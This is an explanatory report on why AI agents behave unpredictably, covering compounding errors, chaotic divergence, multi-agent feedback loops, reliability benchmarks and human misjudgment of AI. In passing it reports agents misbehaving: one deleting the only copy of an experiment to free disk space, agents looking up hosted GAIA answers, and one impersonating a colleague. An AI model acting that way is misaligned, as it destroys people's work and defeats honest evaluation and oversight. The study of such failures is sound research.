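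Sinha and colleagues tested whether a model's earlier errors lead it to make more. They gave models a list of words, each with a number attached, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Most models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best of that group fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. The researchers then planted wrong answers in the record of a model's earlier turns. The more errors the record contained, the more new ones the model made, and larger models showed the same effect.

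Models trained to reason before answering did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. In a separate test with all the words in a single turn, OpenAI's GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with a success rate of at least 80%, while Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet could add up 432 at that rate. Both models date from 2025. The task was far simpler than real work because it supplied the plan and the facts.

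Models that reason still need outside correction. In the counting task of *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), a corrupted count persisted until someone stated the right one, and a single correction did not reliably last.

With enough checking, an AI system can avoid compounding errors almost entirely. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that solved a 20-disk version of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle in over a million steps. It handled each move separately, asked for an answer several times and took a vote. Voting works unusually well in that puzzle because each move has a definite right answer that depends only on where the disks are. Voting would help less with a job where the hard part is deciding what to do next.

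### Feedback

An agent's actions usually affect the situations it faces later. The file it opens determines what it reads next, and what it reads affects which file it opens after that. In a list of sums written out in advance, by contrast, the answer to one sum doesn't change the next.

Two attempts at the same task can therefore diverge early. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs by coding agents and found that attempts often split within the first few percent of the text, then followed different strategies. Attempts split even when the researchers set the models to always choose the most likely next word, because tiny rounding differences in the computer's arithmetic can change which word is chosen when two are nearly tied. How soon attempts split varies by model. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), a Llama model's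 attempts had diverged by the second step on about half of tasks, compared with 4–6% for Claude and GPT-5.

An early step can settle the outcome while looking harmless. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) took failed runs by a coding agent, restored the computer to its state at various points, and let the agent continue many times from each. The share of continuations that succeeded estimated the agent's remaining chance of success at that point. In one run, before the agent had changed any code, a search at step 6 led it to the wrong part of the program, and successes fell from 9 in 32 to none in 32.

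In 17 of the 47 failed runs, a single drop accounted for at least half of the total loss in the chance of success, while in the other 30 the chance fell more gradually. The largest drop typically came a little over a quarter of the way through, though even this resource-intensive method often can't identify the exact step.

Such sensitivity resembles chaos, in which the gap between two nearly identical starting points grows exponentially:

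$$\text{gap}(t) \approx \text{gap}(0) \times e^{\lambda t}$$

where λ is the growth rate. Measuring the starting point ten times more precisely then buys only a fixed amount of extra forecasting time. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) gives the example of pinball, where no intelligence, however great, can plan beyond a few bounces. Chess is different, because a stronger player really could foresee Deep Blue's moves.

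Language models only partly fit this picture. *Chaos in reason* (2026) reports that when a model's internal state was slightly disturbed, the disturbed and undisturbed versions at first wrote identical text, and the difference between their internal states sometimes shrank. Once one word differed, they diverged rapidly. Because text changes in whole words, the growth rate λ has no reliable overall value.

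Runs that pursue the same goal can take different steps and still reach the same outcome. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) gives the example of two runs that arrange a trip. One books the hotel first and the other books the flight first, so a step-by-step comparison would show only disagreement, even though both end with a confirmed trip.

An agent that books the flight first and one that books the hotel first can end up with the same trip if the order of booking doesn't matter. But if the hotel is non-refundable and the only flight left arrives a day late, the traveller whose hotel was booked first has paid for an empty room. Paths tend to converge when the agent can tell that it is off course and can still undo what it has done, and they stay apart when an early action uses up money, time or the only copy of something.

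### Agents that react to each other

When several agents share an environment, each agent's actions become part of what the others see. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) lists feedback loops, cycles, chaos and sudden shifts in group behavior among the ways this can destabilize a system.

A simple loop shows how. Suppose a small change shifts the behavior of two agents by an amount *d*, and each then responds to the other's latest shift with a further shift *g* times as large. The total shift in each is

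$$d\,(1 + g + g^2 + \dots) = \frac{d}{1-g}$$

when *g* lies between −1 and 1. If *g* is 0.5, interaction doubles the original effect. If it is −0.5, so that each agent leans against the other, a third of the effect disappears. If *g* is 1 or more, the shift keeps growing until something outside the loop stops it.

Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, measured how much a change in a prompt's wording is amplified in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Both earn 3 points if they cooperate, but a lone defector earns 5 and the other player gets nothing. The researchers described the same character to a model in two ways, one plain and one more descriptive, and had it play ten rounds. Against four opponents with fixed strategies, the change of wording shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation rate by an average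 of 27 percentage points. When two copies of GPT-5.2 played each other, cooperation fell by 75 percentage points, from 98% to 23%.

Three of the fixed opponents ignored the model's moves, so there was little chance of a feedback loop. A second copy of the model did react, and each defection gave the other copy a reason to defect. Interaction also amplified the effect for a Claude and a Gemini model but reduced it for a DeepSeek model. Someone who had tested each model only against fixed opponents could not have predicted whether interaction would amplify or reduce the effect.

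### How surprises become harm

Unpredictable behavior need not cause harm. If an agent drifts off task while drafting a poem, it only wastes some electricity. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan et al., 2023) associates growing agency with four characteristics: how far a system can pursue a goal without being told how, how directly it affects the world, how strongly it acts as though pursuing an objective, and how far ahead it plans.

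The first of these, underspecification, gives the mechanisms more opportunities to operate. Nobody can write instructions for every situation that an agent might reach, and a longer chain of actions leads to more situations that nobody anticipated. The agent then decides for itself what to do, and sometimes it does what *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) calls specification gaming, which means meeting the stated objective in an easier way that the user didn't intend. Directness then lets the result take effect without going through a person, which *The AI Agent Index* (2025) counts among the risks specific to agents.

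One run that Rahman and colleagues examined combines all of this. An agent building a software project ran out of disk space, so it deleted the largest directory it could find. The directory held the only copy of a long-running experiment, so weeks of computation were lost, but the automatic test recorded the task as solved. Nobody had told the agent to keep that directory, because nobody had expected the disk to fill up.

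### What an approval step removes

Approval lowers the error rate, so errors still compound but more slowly. If a reviewer catches and corrects nine in ten errors made by the 99% agent, the agent's chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. If the reviewer catches half, it rises to 61%.

A reviewer who sees only the actions that look important will miss the start of many failures. In the runs Shen and colleagues studied, 81% of the decisive steps, where the failures began, only read information, and 6% edited a file. The reviewer could still reject the bad edit that followed. But finding the origin of a failure is hard even in hindsight: four AI judges that read the full transcripts identified the decisive step in only 7 of 188 answers.

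Noticing that something is wrong may be easier. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 72% of 95 failed runs contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and that in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. An AI model annotated the runs. The study included only failures, so its figures don't show how many false alarms a reviewer would raise in successful runs.

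*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,184 failed runs by coding agents. Half had made the decisive error by step 7, and half were past recovery by about step 12, but it was about step 16 before half showed any outward sign of trouble. A reviewer who waits for a visible problem will therefore often step in after the run can no longer be recovered.

When a reviewer approves each action, feedback can still send an agent down an unexpected path, but the reviewer doesn't have to predict the whole path. They only have to judge the next action, in the situation the agent has actually reached. AI Impacts makes a similar point about the weather, which people can partly control by seeding clouds if they keep adjusting as conditions change.

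Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent its remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. Almost anyone asked to approve the new name would have refused, though few would have predicted this behaviour at the outset.

Human approval does least to reduce the unpredictability that comes from agents interacting with each other. A person who reviews one agent doesn't see what the others are doing, and each action may be reasonable by itself, such as defecting against an opponent who has just defected. Review does slow down the resulting loop of retaliation, which gives people time to notice it, but somebody has to watch the whole group to break it.

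### More unpredictability, or a new kind?

A sceptic can accept all three mechanisms and still say that autonomy increases unpredictability without creating a new kind, because the same mechanisms exist elsewhere. Building contractors' errors compound, weather is chaotic, and markets have feedback loops. In the earlier formula, *N* × *p* × (1 − *c*), autonomy would raise *N*, the number of actions, and lower *c*, the share of surprises caught, but it would not change *p*, the chance that any one action is a surprise.

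The sceptic seems right that unsupervised action adds no new kind of unpredictability, since a supervised agent can show all four forms. But *p* does change. In the computer-use runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, a step was wrong 5.3% of the time after a correct step and 58.1% of the time after a wrong one. If a reviewer corrected every wrong step immediately, the agent's error rate would be 5.3%. Without a reviewer, it would be about 11%, assuming that the chance of an error depends only on whether the previous step was wrong.

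Records of supervised work can therefore make an agent look more reliable than it will be when it works alone. They also contain few of the situations that an agent reaches only after several uncorrected mistakes, such as waiting 81 turns for a reply to a message it sent to the wrong person. To learn how an agent behaves in those situations, an operator has to let it run unsupervised, preferably where its mistakes can do no damage.

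## Repeated-run experiments: whether agents do the same thing twice

The most direct way to measure run-to-run unpredictability is to give an agent the same task several times and compare the results. But benchmarks usually run each task once and report the share that succeeded, so an agent that always fails the same tasks can get the same score as one that fails at random.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) repeated tasks with 15 models to find out whether agents had become more dependable as they became more capable. The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and were released between March 2024 and May 2026.

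### How to score reliability

Rabanser and colleagues used two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, file reading and several steps of reasoning, and each has one short correct answer. In τ-bench, the agent handles requests such as flight changes from an airline customer played by another language model. The agent succeeds if the booking database ends up in the right state. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the team kept only the other 26.

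They ran every task five times under identical conditions, then again with something changed. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rewrote each instruction five ways in the style of hurried users, with typos and abbreviations. In other runs, either one in five tool calls had a simulated fault, such as a timeout, or dates and data fields came in a different format. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100, and GPT-4o checked the record for broken rules.

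Rabanser and colleagues divide reliability into four dimensions. Consistency is whether an agent behaves the same way when nothing has changed. Robustness is whether it still succeeds when the wording, data format or tools change. Predictability, in their narrow sense, is whether a user can tell from the agent's stated confidence when it has succeeded. Safety covers how often the agent breaks rules and how badly. The overall score averages the first three and leaves out safety, because averaging would obscure the danger of an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1%.

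The most important measure for run-to-run unpredictability is outcome consistency. If $p_t$ is the share of runs of task *t* that succeed, and there are *T* tasks, it is

$$C = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2p_t - 1)^2$$

A task's consistency is 1 if every run ends the same way and 0 if exactly half of the runs succeed. Suppose two agents both succeed 80% of the time. One always solves the same 80% of tasks and fails the rest, so its consistency is 1, and its operator can find out which tasks it fails and give them to someone else. The other has an 80% chance of solving each task on any run, so its operator can't pick out a set of tasks that it reliably solves. Its consistency is (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36, and its chance of solving a given task five times out of five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

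With only five runs, luck can distort this score. The agent with an 80% chance on every task will sometimes succeed five times in a row, so its measured consistency would average about 0.49. The team's preprint had a worse problem, a formula error described on Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online dashboard. The error gave a task zero unless all its runs agreed, so four successes in five scored the same as three. The published version corrects this and closes several leaks through which agents could reach GAIA's answers. In many cases, agents had gone straight to a website that hosted a copy of the answers.

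Confidence needs more than one measure. Calibration compares the agent's stated confidence with its actual success rate. The team sorts *N* tasks into groups by confidence, and for each group *b* of $n_b$ tasks takes the gap between the average confidence $\bar{c}_b$ and the share solved $\bar{y}_b$:

$$\text{calibration} = 1 - \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,|\bar{y}_b - \bar{c}_b|$$

Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen failure:

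$$\text{discrimination} = \frac{\text{success–failure pairs where the success has the higher rating}}{\text{all success–failure pairs}}$$

Random ratings would score about 0.5. The Brier score rewards both qualities at once. With $c_i$ as the confidence on task *i*, and $y_i$ as 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, the team's version is

$$\text{Brier} = 1 - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

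An agent that solves 80% of its tasks and reports 80% confidence on all of them has perfect calibration and a Brier score of 0.84, but its ratings don't help a user decide which answers to check. If it reported 95% on every success and 30% on every failure, its calibration would drop to 0.90, but its discrimination would be 1 and its Brier score would improve to 0.98. A user who checked only the low-confidence answers would then catch every mistake.

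### Success rose faster than consistency

Averaged over both benchmarks, Claude 3 Haiku, the oldest model in the study, succeeded 16.7% of the time and had an overall reliability of 0.69. Gemini 3.5 Flash, the newest, succeeded 80.0% of the time and had a reliability of 0.85. Rabanser and colleagues call the gain in reliability over these two years small. How small it looks depends somewhat on the scale, because reliability started much closer to its maximum than the success rate did. Measured by the distance from a perfect score, reliability still improved less, with failures falling by about three quarters and the shortfall in reliability by about half.

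The average also hides large differences between measures. The table gives GAIA scores for seven of the models, taken from Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA and its *Provider* page for Google. The last column is the success rate on reworded instructions divided by the rate on the originals.

| Model | Released | Success | Outcome consistency | Calibration | Discrimination | Reworded instructions |
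|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 12.9% | 0.84 | 0.38 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 52.5% | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | April 2025 | 46.7% | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 33.2% | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 76.2% | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 62.8% | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.91 |
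| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | 79.2% | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.88 |

GPT-5.5 solved nearly twice as many GAIA questions as GPT-5.2, but its outcome consistency rose only from 0.58 to 0.60. With five runs per question, a score of 0.60 means that about one in four pairs of runs on the same question ended differently. Consistency improved more in Google's models, by about 0.1 from one generation to the next.

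Consistency on the airline tasks was 0.829 for GPT-5.5, 0.795 for GPT-5.2 and 0.761 for Claude 3 Haiku, according to Princeton's pages *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. These scores are arithmetically possible with three runs per task but not with the five that the paper describes. If each task was run three times, GPT-5.5 got the same result every time on 21 of the 26 tasks, GPT-5.2 on 20 and Claude 3 Haiku on 19.

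An agent that fails a task every time counts as consistent on that task, and this explains most of Claude 3 Haiku's consistency. Its success rate of 20.5% implies that it failed at least 16 of its 19 consistent tasks every time, whereas GPT-5.5 solved at least 18 of its 21 every time. This complicates one of the team's more surprising findings, that smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones.

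But low capability doesn't explain all inconsistency. Gemini 3.5 Flash, a smaller and cheaper model, succeeded about as often as Gemini 3.1 Pro and was slightly more consistent on both benchmarks. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they can solve a problem in more ways. They didn't test this explanation directly.

Agents also varied in how they worked. The team compared how often each run used each type of action, such as a search or a file edit, and how many changes would turn one run's sequence of actions into another's. Agents tended to choose similar actions but in a different order. On GAIA, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.82 for consistency in the mix of actions and 0.61 for consistency in their order. From Gemini 2.5 Pro to 3.1 Pro, outcome consistency rose by 0.10 while consistency of order fell by 0.10, so the newer model reached the same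 result more often but varied more in the order of its steps. This is awkward for an auditor who has to approve the procedure, though not for someone who only wants the answer. The amount of computing used also varied widely between runs, especially on GAIA.

### Faults, rewording and broken rules

Most models performed well under simulated faults. GPT-5.2 was an exception on GAIA, where its success rate with faulty tools was 62% of its normal rate. The faults did not lower GPT-5.5's success rate. This improvement accounts for most of the rise in overall reliability on GAIA, from 0.72 for GPT-5.2 to 0.79 for GPT-5.5.

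Surprisingly, rewording the instructions did more damage than problems such as an unresponsive server. One rewritten question asked for the "population of capital of the country w/ eiffel tower?" With questions in this style, Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 31% of its normal success rate on GAIA, while Gemini 3.5 Flash lost 12%. GPT-5.5 lost nothing on the airline tasks. Rabanser and colleagues think the airline's short list of permitted actions limits the harm from a misreading. They think an agent that reads a GAIA question slightly differently may start an entirely different search and build on its results.

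The test compares average success rates, so it can miss some sensitivity to wording. If rewording makes an agent fail five tasks it used to solve and solve five it used to fail, it still gets a perfect score. A rewritten question that accidentally dropped a detail would make the agent look more fragile than it is. *Consistency as a Testable Property* (Raj, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) proposes statistical methods for measuring how consistent agents are when the wording changes but the meaning stays the same.

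Calibration improved more clearly than consistency. Claude models were the best calibrated, and Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model that was consistently underconfident on GAIA. But better calibration did not always bring better discrimination. Between Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3.5 Flash, calibration on GAIA rose from 0.63 to 0.79 while discrimination fell from 0.77 to 0.57. The newer model's confidence was closer to its overall accuracy but did little to separate the questions it got right from those it got wrong. On the airline tasks, OpenAI's models improved on both measures, with discrimination rising from 0.57 for GPT-5.2 to 0.72 for GPT-5.5.

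Newer models also broke fewer rules. Claude 3 Haiku broke at least one rule in 64% of its airline runs, compared with 5% for GPT-5.2 and 6% for GPT-5.5. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation. Rabanser and colleagues describe most violations as low to moderate in severity, but GPT-5.5's violations averaged 0.6 on a scale where medium is 0.5 and high is 1. That average comes from about five runs, too few to show whether violations are becoming milder. The sample is also far too small to find rare violations.

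### Why identical runs differ

The temperature setting controls how randomly a language model chooses its words. At zero, the model always chooses the most probable word. Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero where they could, but runs still differed.

One reason is that computers round decimals, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions. In the arithmetic most programs use, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. AI companies' servers process many users' requests together, and both the number of requests and the scheduling of parallel calculations can change the order of the additions. The resulting difference can be enough to change a word in the output, as in the coding runs that Bjarnason and colleagues collected. A user who sends the same request at a busy hour and a quiet one may therefore get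 different answers.

The task itself can also change between runs. GAIA agents browse live websites, whose content varies, and the model playing the airline's customer may phrase a reply differently.

Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, don't let users set the temperature, so the team ran them at their default settings. Random word choice may therefore have affected their scores. The team classes six of the 15 models as reasoning models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7. Most of the six are recent, so the comparison over time is unfair to newer models, and consistency may have improved more than the scores show. The other models may be less consistent in real use than in the test, because operators often choose a higher temperature to get better results.

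### Failing the same way or a different way

Outcome consistency treats all failures alike. An agent that gives five different wrong answers to a GAIA question gets the same perfect consistency score as one that gives the same wrong answer five times. The difference matters for foreseeing harm, because a repeated mistake is easier to anticipate and may have a single cause. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) studied whether future AI systems are more likely to fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by doing things that serve no goal.

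They split a model's error on a task into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias is how far the model's average behavior is from the right answer, and variance is how much individual attempts scatter around that average. Their main measure, error-incoherence, is the share of the total error that comes from variance:

$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\sum \text{variance}}{\sum \text{error}}$$

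Suppose a coding agent's work passes a test with probability *p*. Counting a pass as 1 and a failure as 0, its average squared error is 1 − *p*. Bias contributes (1 − *p*)² of this and variance contributes *p*(1 − *p*), so the error-incoherence, which is the share of error due to variance, is *p*. An agent that always fails the test has an incoherence of 0, while one that fails one time in ten has an incoherence of 0.9, because its failures are mostly due to chance. For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues used a similar split based on the probability that the model assigns to each option.

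They tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3, a family of open models in several sizes. All were released in 2025. The tasks were science and general-knowledge questions, repairs to real software, and questions about safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. They usually collected at least 30 attempts per question. Sonnet 4 answered one question about disconnection differently on almost every attempt.

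Errors were more incoherent on questions where models reasoned for longer. Difficulty could explain this, since harder questions take more reasoning. To control for difficulty, Hägele and colleagues also compared attempts at the same question, splitting them into those with more reasoning than usual for that question and those with less. The longer attempts were substantially more incoherent, though about equally accurate. The same was true of software repairs that took more actions.

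That comparison rules out differences between questions as the cause, but it doesn't prove that reasoning for longer makes a model erratic, because a model may reason for longer when an attempt is already going badly. Giving models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced incoherence, as did averaging over several attempts. The finding is therefore not a reason for operators to cut the budget.

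Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. Compared with those of smaller models, their remaining errors were more coherent on easy questions, but less coherent or about the same on the hardest. Hägele and colleagues call the trend on hard questions noisy, and the largest of these models has only 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers set in training. In a separate experiment, they trained small models to imitate a program that searches step by step for the lowest point on a curved surface. There, too, variance made up a growing share of the error as the models got larger.

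They conclude that failures of very capable AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the determined pursuit of a bad goal. The data support this only indirectly, because bias in these tests means making the same mistake each time, and a model that always picks the same wrong answer in chemistry isn't pursuing a goal. A small bias can also be worse than a large variance if the consistent mistake is dangerous.

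### What the two studies have in common

Rabanser and colleagues found reasoning models generally more reliable than other models, while Hägele and colleagues found that longer reasoning goes with more erratic failure. Both can be true, because the first study compares different models and the second compares attempts by the same model. A model trained to reason can be steadier than one that isn't and still be least steady on the attempts where it reasons longest.

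The studies also use different denominators. Error-incoherence can rise while a model becomes more consistent, as long as its systematic errors shrink faster than its random ones. For tasks that simply succeed or fail, outcome consistency *C* and the average success rate *a* are enough to calculate it:

$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{1 - C}{4(1 - a)}$$

The agent that solves every task 80% of the time has an incoherence of 0.64/0.8, or 0.8. For the GAIA scores, the formula gives roughly 0.16 for GPT-5.2 and 0.27 for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 was slightly more consistent and failed much less often, but chance accounted for a larger share of its failures. This fits what Hägele and colleagues saw in older models. As models improve, a list of the tasks they failed last month becomes a poorer guide to which ones they will fail next month.

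### Limits, and whether capability makes reliability redundant

GAIA and the 26 airline tasks don't cover everything people use agents for, and results differed a good deal between the two. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 gives an overall consistency of 0.61 on GAIA and 0.84 on τ-bench. Rabanser and colleagues also ran each benchmark with only one scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools, and a different scaffold might change the scores. GPT-4o, which judged whether agents broke rules, is older and weaker than most of the models it judged. The newest models in the study largely showed the same pattern as the earlier ones, but none came out after May 2026.

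Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability should be measured separately from capability. They accept the objection that a perfectly capable agent would also be consistent, but reply that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks and that researchers keep making the tasks harder. Two agents with the same success rate can differ greatly in reliability, like the pair that both solve 80% of tasks. They also point out that a high success rate on a benchmark's own wording doesn't guarantee success when other people word the tasks differently.

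The objection gets stronger as agents improve. Outcome consistency can be as low as 0.36 at an average success rate of 80%, but it can't fall below 0.81 at 95% or 0.96 at 99%. On tasks that agents almost always complete, an operator can therefore learn most of what a consistency score would show from the success rate. But a consistency of 0.96 can still be a problem for an agent that works unsupervised. If the agent has a 1% chance of failing on every task, it will fail about 10,000 times in a million, and its operator can't avoid those failures by withholding particular tasks.

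## Studies of whether people can tell where a system will fail

An operator can keep an agent away from tasks it fails every time, but only after finding out which ones they are. Nobody can test every task beforehand, so people watch a system do a few tasks and guess how it will do on the rest. Capability unpredictability therefore depends partly on how well they guess.

### Judging an AI like a person

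Experiments summarised in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) found that people are good at using another person's performance on one task to predict their performance on a different task, but bad at doing the same for a language model. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), participants expected an AI's abilities to be highly correlated even after seeing that they weren't.

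Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, use the term "human projection" for the assumption that whatever people find hard is also hard for AI. They gave 414 school mathematics problems to people and to ChatGPT 3.5. ChatGPT got 82% correct and people got 67%, but ChatGPT's mistakes were unrelated to how hard people found a problem. Other participants then earned money for predicting the results. Their confidence in ChatGPT still fell as problems got harder for people, about half as steeply as their confidence in a human did.

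In an experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux, participants chose 60 times whether to give a problem to a person or to an AI, and saw the result each time. People solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both. The best policy was therefore to give the AI only the hard problems. Giving it everything meant solving about one fewer problem in 20. After 60 rounds of feedback, 34% of participants were still giving the AI everything when it had a name and a chatty manner, compared with 15% when the same AI was presented as a plain "black box". The share who found the best policy was 55% with the chatty version and 73% with the black box.

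Projection can also make people trust a system too little. Dreyfuss and Raux showed parents real mistakes by a chatbot that gives parenting advice. For example, a chatbot asked which car seat to buy might explain where in the car to install one, or it might recommend a baby food. Both answers are useless, but the second is a mistake no person would make. Of the parents who saw the stranger mistakes, 39% chose to receive a link to the chatbot, compared with 49% of those who saw the more human ones. Most of the chatbot's answers were very useful.

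A more recent experiment by Anthis, Cha and colleagues, *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), did not find this effect on use. They showed 577 American adults an AI tool that drew diagrams and got one, three or five out of ten wrong, with the errors on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool to win $0.50. Average bids were $0.23 after errors on easy diagrams and $0.25 after errors on hard ones, a difference that chance could explain. Participants had seen a summary of the tool's errors, and the pattern was easy to spot. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may not mind an odd pattern of failure as long as they can learn it.

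### How a better model can lead to worse choices

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, point out that a model's performance in use depends on which questions people choose to give it. They imagine one model that answers every arithmetic question correctly and nothing else. A second model can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which students learn first. The second model is at least as good as the first on every question.

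A user who tries the first model soon learns to give it only arithmetic, and gets no wrong answers. The same user is impressed by the second model's multivariable calculus and gives it all their mathematics. With ten questions of each of three kinds, the second model gets 20 right and 10 wrong. It does more useful work than the first, but the user believes its ten wrong answers.

To find out how people really generalise, Vafa and colleagues asked survey participants how likely a language model was to answer a certain question correctly. They then showed each participant how a model had answered a different question, and let them revise their estimate. This produced 18,972 examples across 79 tasks, from law to logic puzzles. The researchers trained a small language model on these examples and used it to estimate what people would come to believe about eight larger models. They scored the match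 between belief and performance on each question as

$$y\,b + \alpha\,(1-y)(1-b)$$

where *b* is the person's confidence that the model will be right, *y* is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and *α* is the weight on wrong answers. They then rescaled the average to run from 0 to 1. An *α* of 1 describes someone who relies on a model whenever they are more than 50% confident in it, and an *α* of 99 someone who demands 99% confidence.

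| Confidence the user demands | Alpaca (7B) | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.466 | 0.569 |
| 90% | 0.397 | 0.408 |
| 95% | 0.393 | 0.386 |
| 99% | 0.392 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models when mistakes mattered little and the worst when they mattered a lot. The gap in the second case is small, and it comes from 500 sampled pairs of questions and simulated beliefs. At 99%, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubted the answers that turned out to be wrong. The figures imply that people would have been a little over 60% confident in those answers for either model, so although GPT-4 gave fewer wrong answers, people were no better at anticipating them.

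### The jagged frontier

The term "jagged frontier" comes from a 2023 experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, published in a journal in March 2026. Some consultants worked without AI, some had GPT-4, and some had GPT-4 plus a short introduction to prompt writing. Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) reports that on 18 tasks for launching a new product, those with GPT-4 worked about 25% faster and graders rated their work about 32% higher.

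The remaining task looked just as ordinary. Consultants had to recommend a brand strategy using a spreadsheet and interview notes. GPT-4 handled the numbers but missed a crucial clue in the notes. Of the consultants working without AI, 84.5% reached the right answer, compared with 70.6% of those given GPT-4 and 60% of those given both GPT-4 and the introduction to prompts.

The wrong answers were also harder to recognise. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports that, among consultants who got the case wrong, those without AI scored 5.3 out of 10 for the coherence of their recommendation, and those with GPT-4 scored about one and a half points more. A manager who looks for muddled writing as a sign of muddled thinking would have found less of it. But the researchers chose this single task because it lay beyond GPT-4's abilities, so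 the experiment doesn't show how often professionals meet such tasks.

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, tested more systematically whether models fail where people expect them to. They gave 32 models from three families additions, anagrams, geography questions, science questions and text-editing tasks, and rated each item by the percentage of ordinary people they expected to fail it. Models did worse on items that were harder for people, unlike in Dreyfuss and Raux's study, perhaps because these items covered a much wider range of difficulty, with additions of up to 100 digits.

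Zhou and colleagues found that models made mistakes at almost every level of difficulty, including on easy items. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mostly on medium and hard items. Newer models were also less likely to avoid a question they couldn't answer and more likely to give a plausible wrong answer. Participants, most of whom weren't experts, reliably caught errors in the models' answers only on easy additions and on many of the anagrams, which are simple to check.

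These models came out between 2020 and 2023, before models that reason at length, so the specific failures are out of date. Soon afterwards, Zhou and colleagues collected dozens of similar failures by newer models, including OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, but these anecdotes can't show how common such failures were. Performance has nevertheless remained uneven. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes leading systems that match experts on professional tests and still fail at some basic tasks. In October 2026, OpenAI's research agents were similarly far better at monitoring training runs than at writing serving code.

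### Developers who thought they were faster

Experience with a system doesn't necessarily correct a mistaken opinion of it. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, ran a randomised trial for METR with 16 software developers. Each worked on a large project, to which they had contributed for five years on average. They listed 246 real tasks, which took two hours on average, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each one. When they could use AI, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

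AI increased the developers' working time by 19%. They had forecast that it would cut that time by 24%, and afterwards they still estimated that it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts' forecasts were further off, with economists predicting a 39% reduction and machine-learning researchers 38%.

This mistake is about AI's overall effect rather than which tasks it will fail, but it shows how little people may learn from using a tool. Like ordinary users, each developer did a given task only once, with or without AI, and so never saw how long it would have taken the other way.

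The slowdown may be out of date. METR (2026) repeated the experiment with newer tools, starting in August 2025. Ten of the original developers were 18% faster with AI (95% confidence interval from 38% faster to 9% slower), and 47 new recruits were 4% faster (from 15% faster to 9% slower). METR considers this very weak evidence for the size of any improvement and thinks the true gain is probably larger. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and others refused to take part. The forecast of a 24% saving was badly wrong in early 2025 but may have been about right a year later, so even a correct opinion of an AI tool can soon be out of date.

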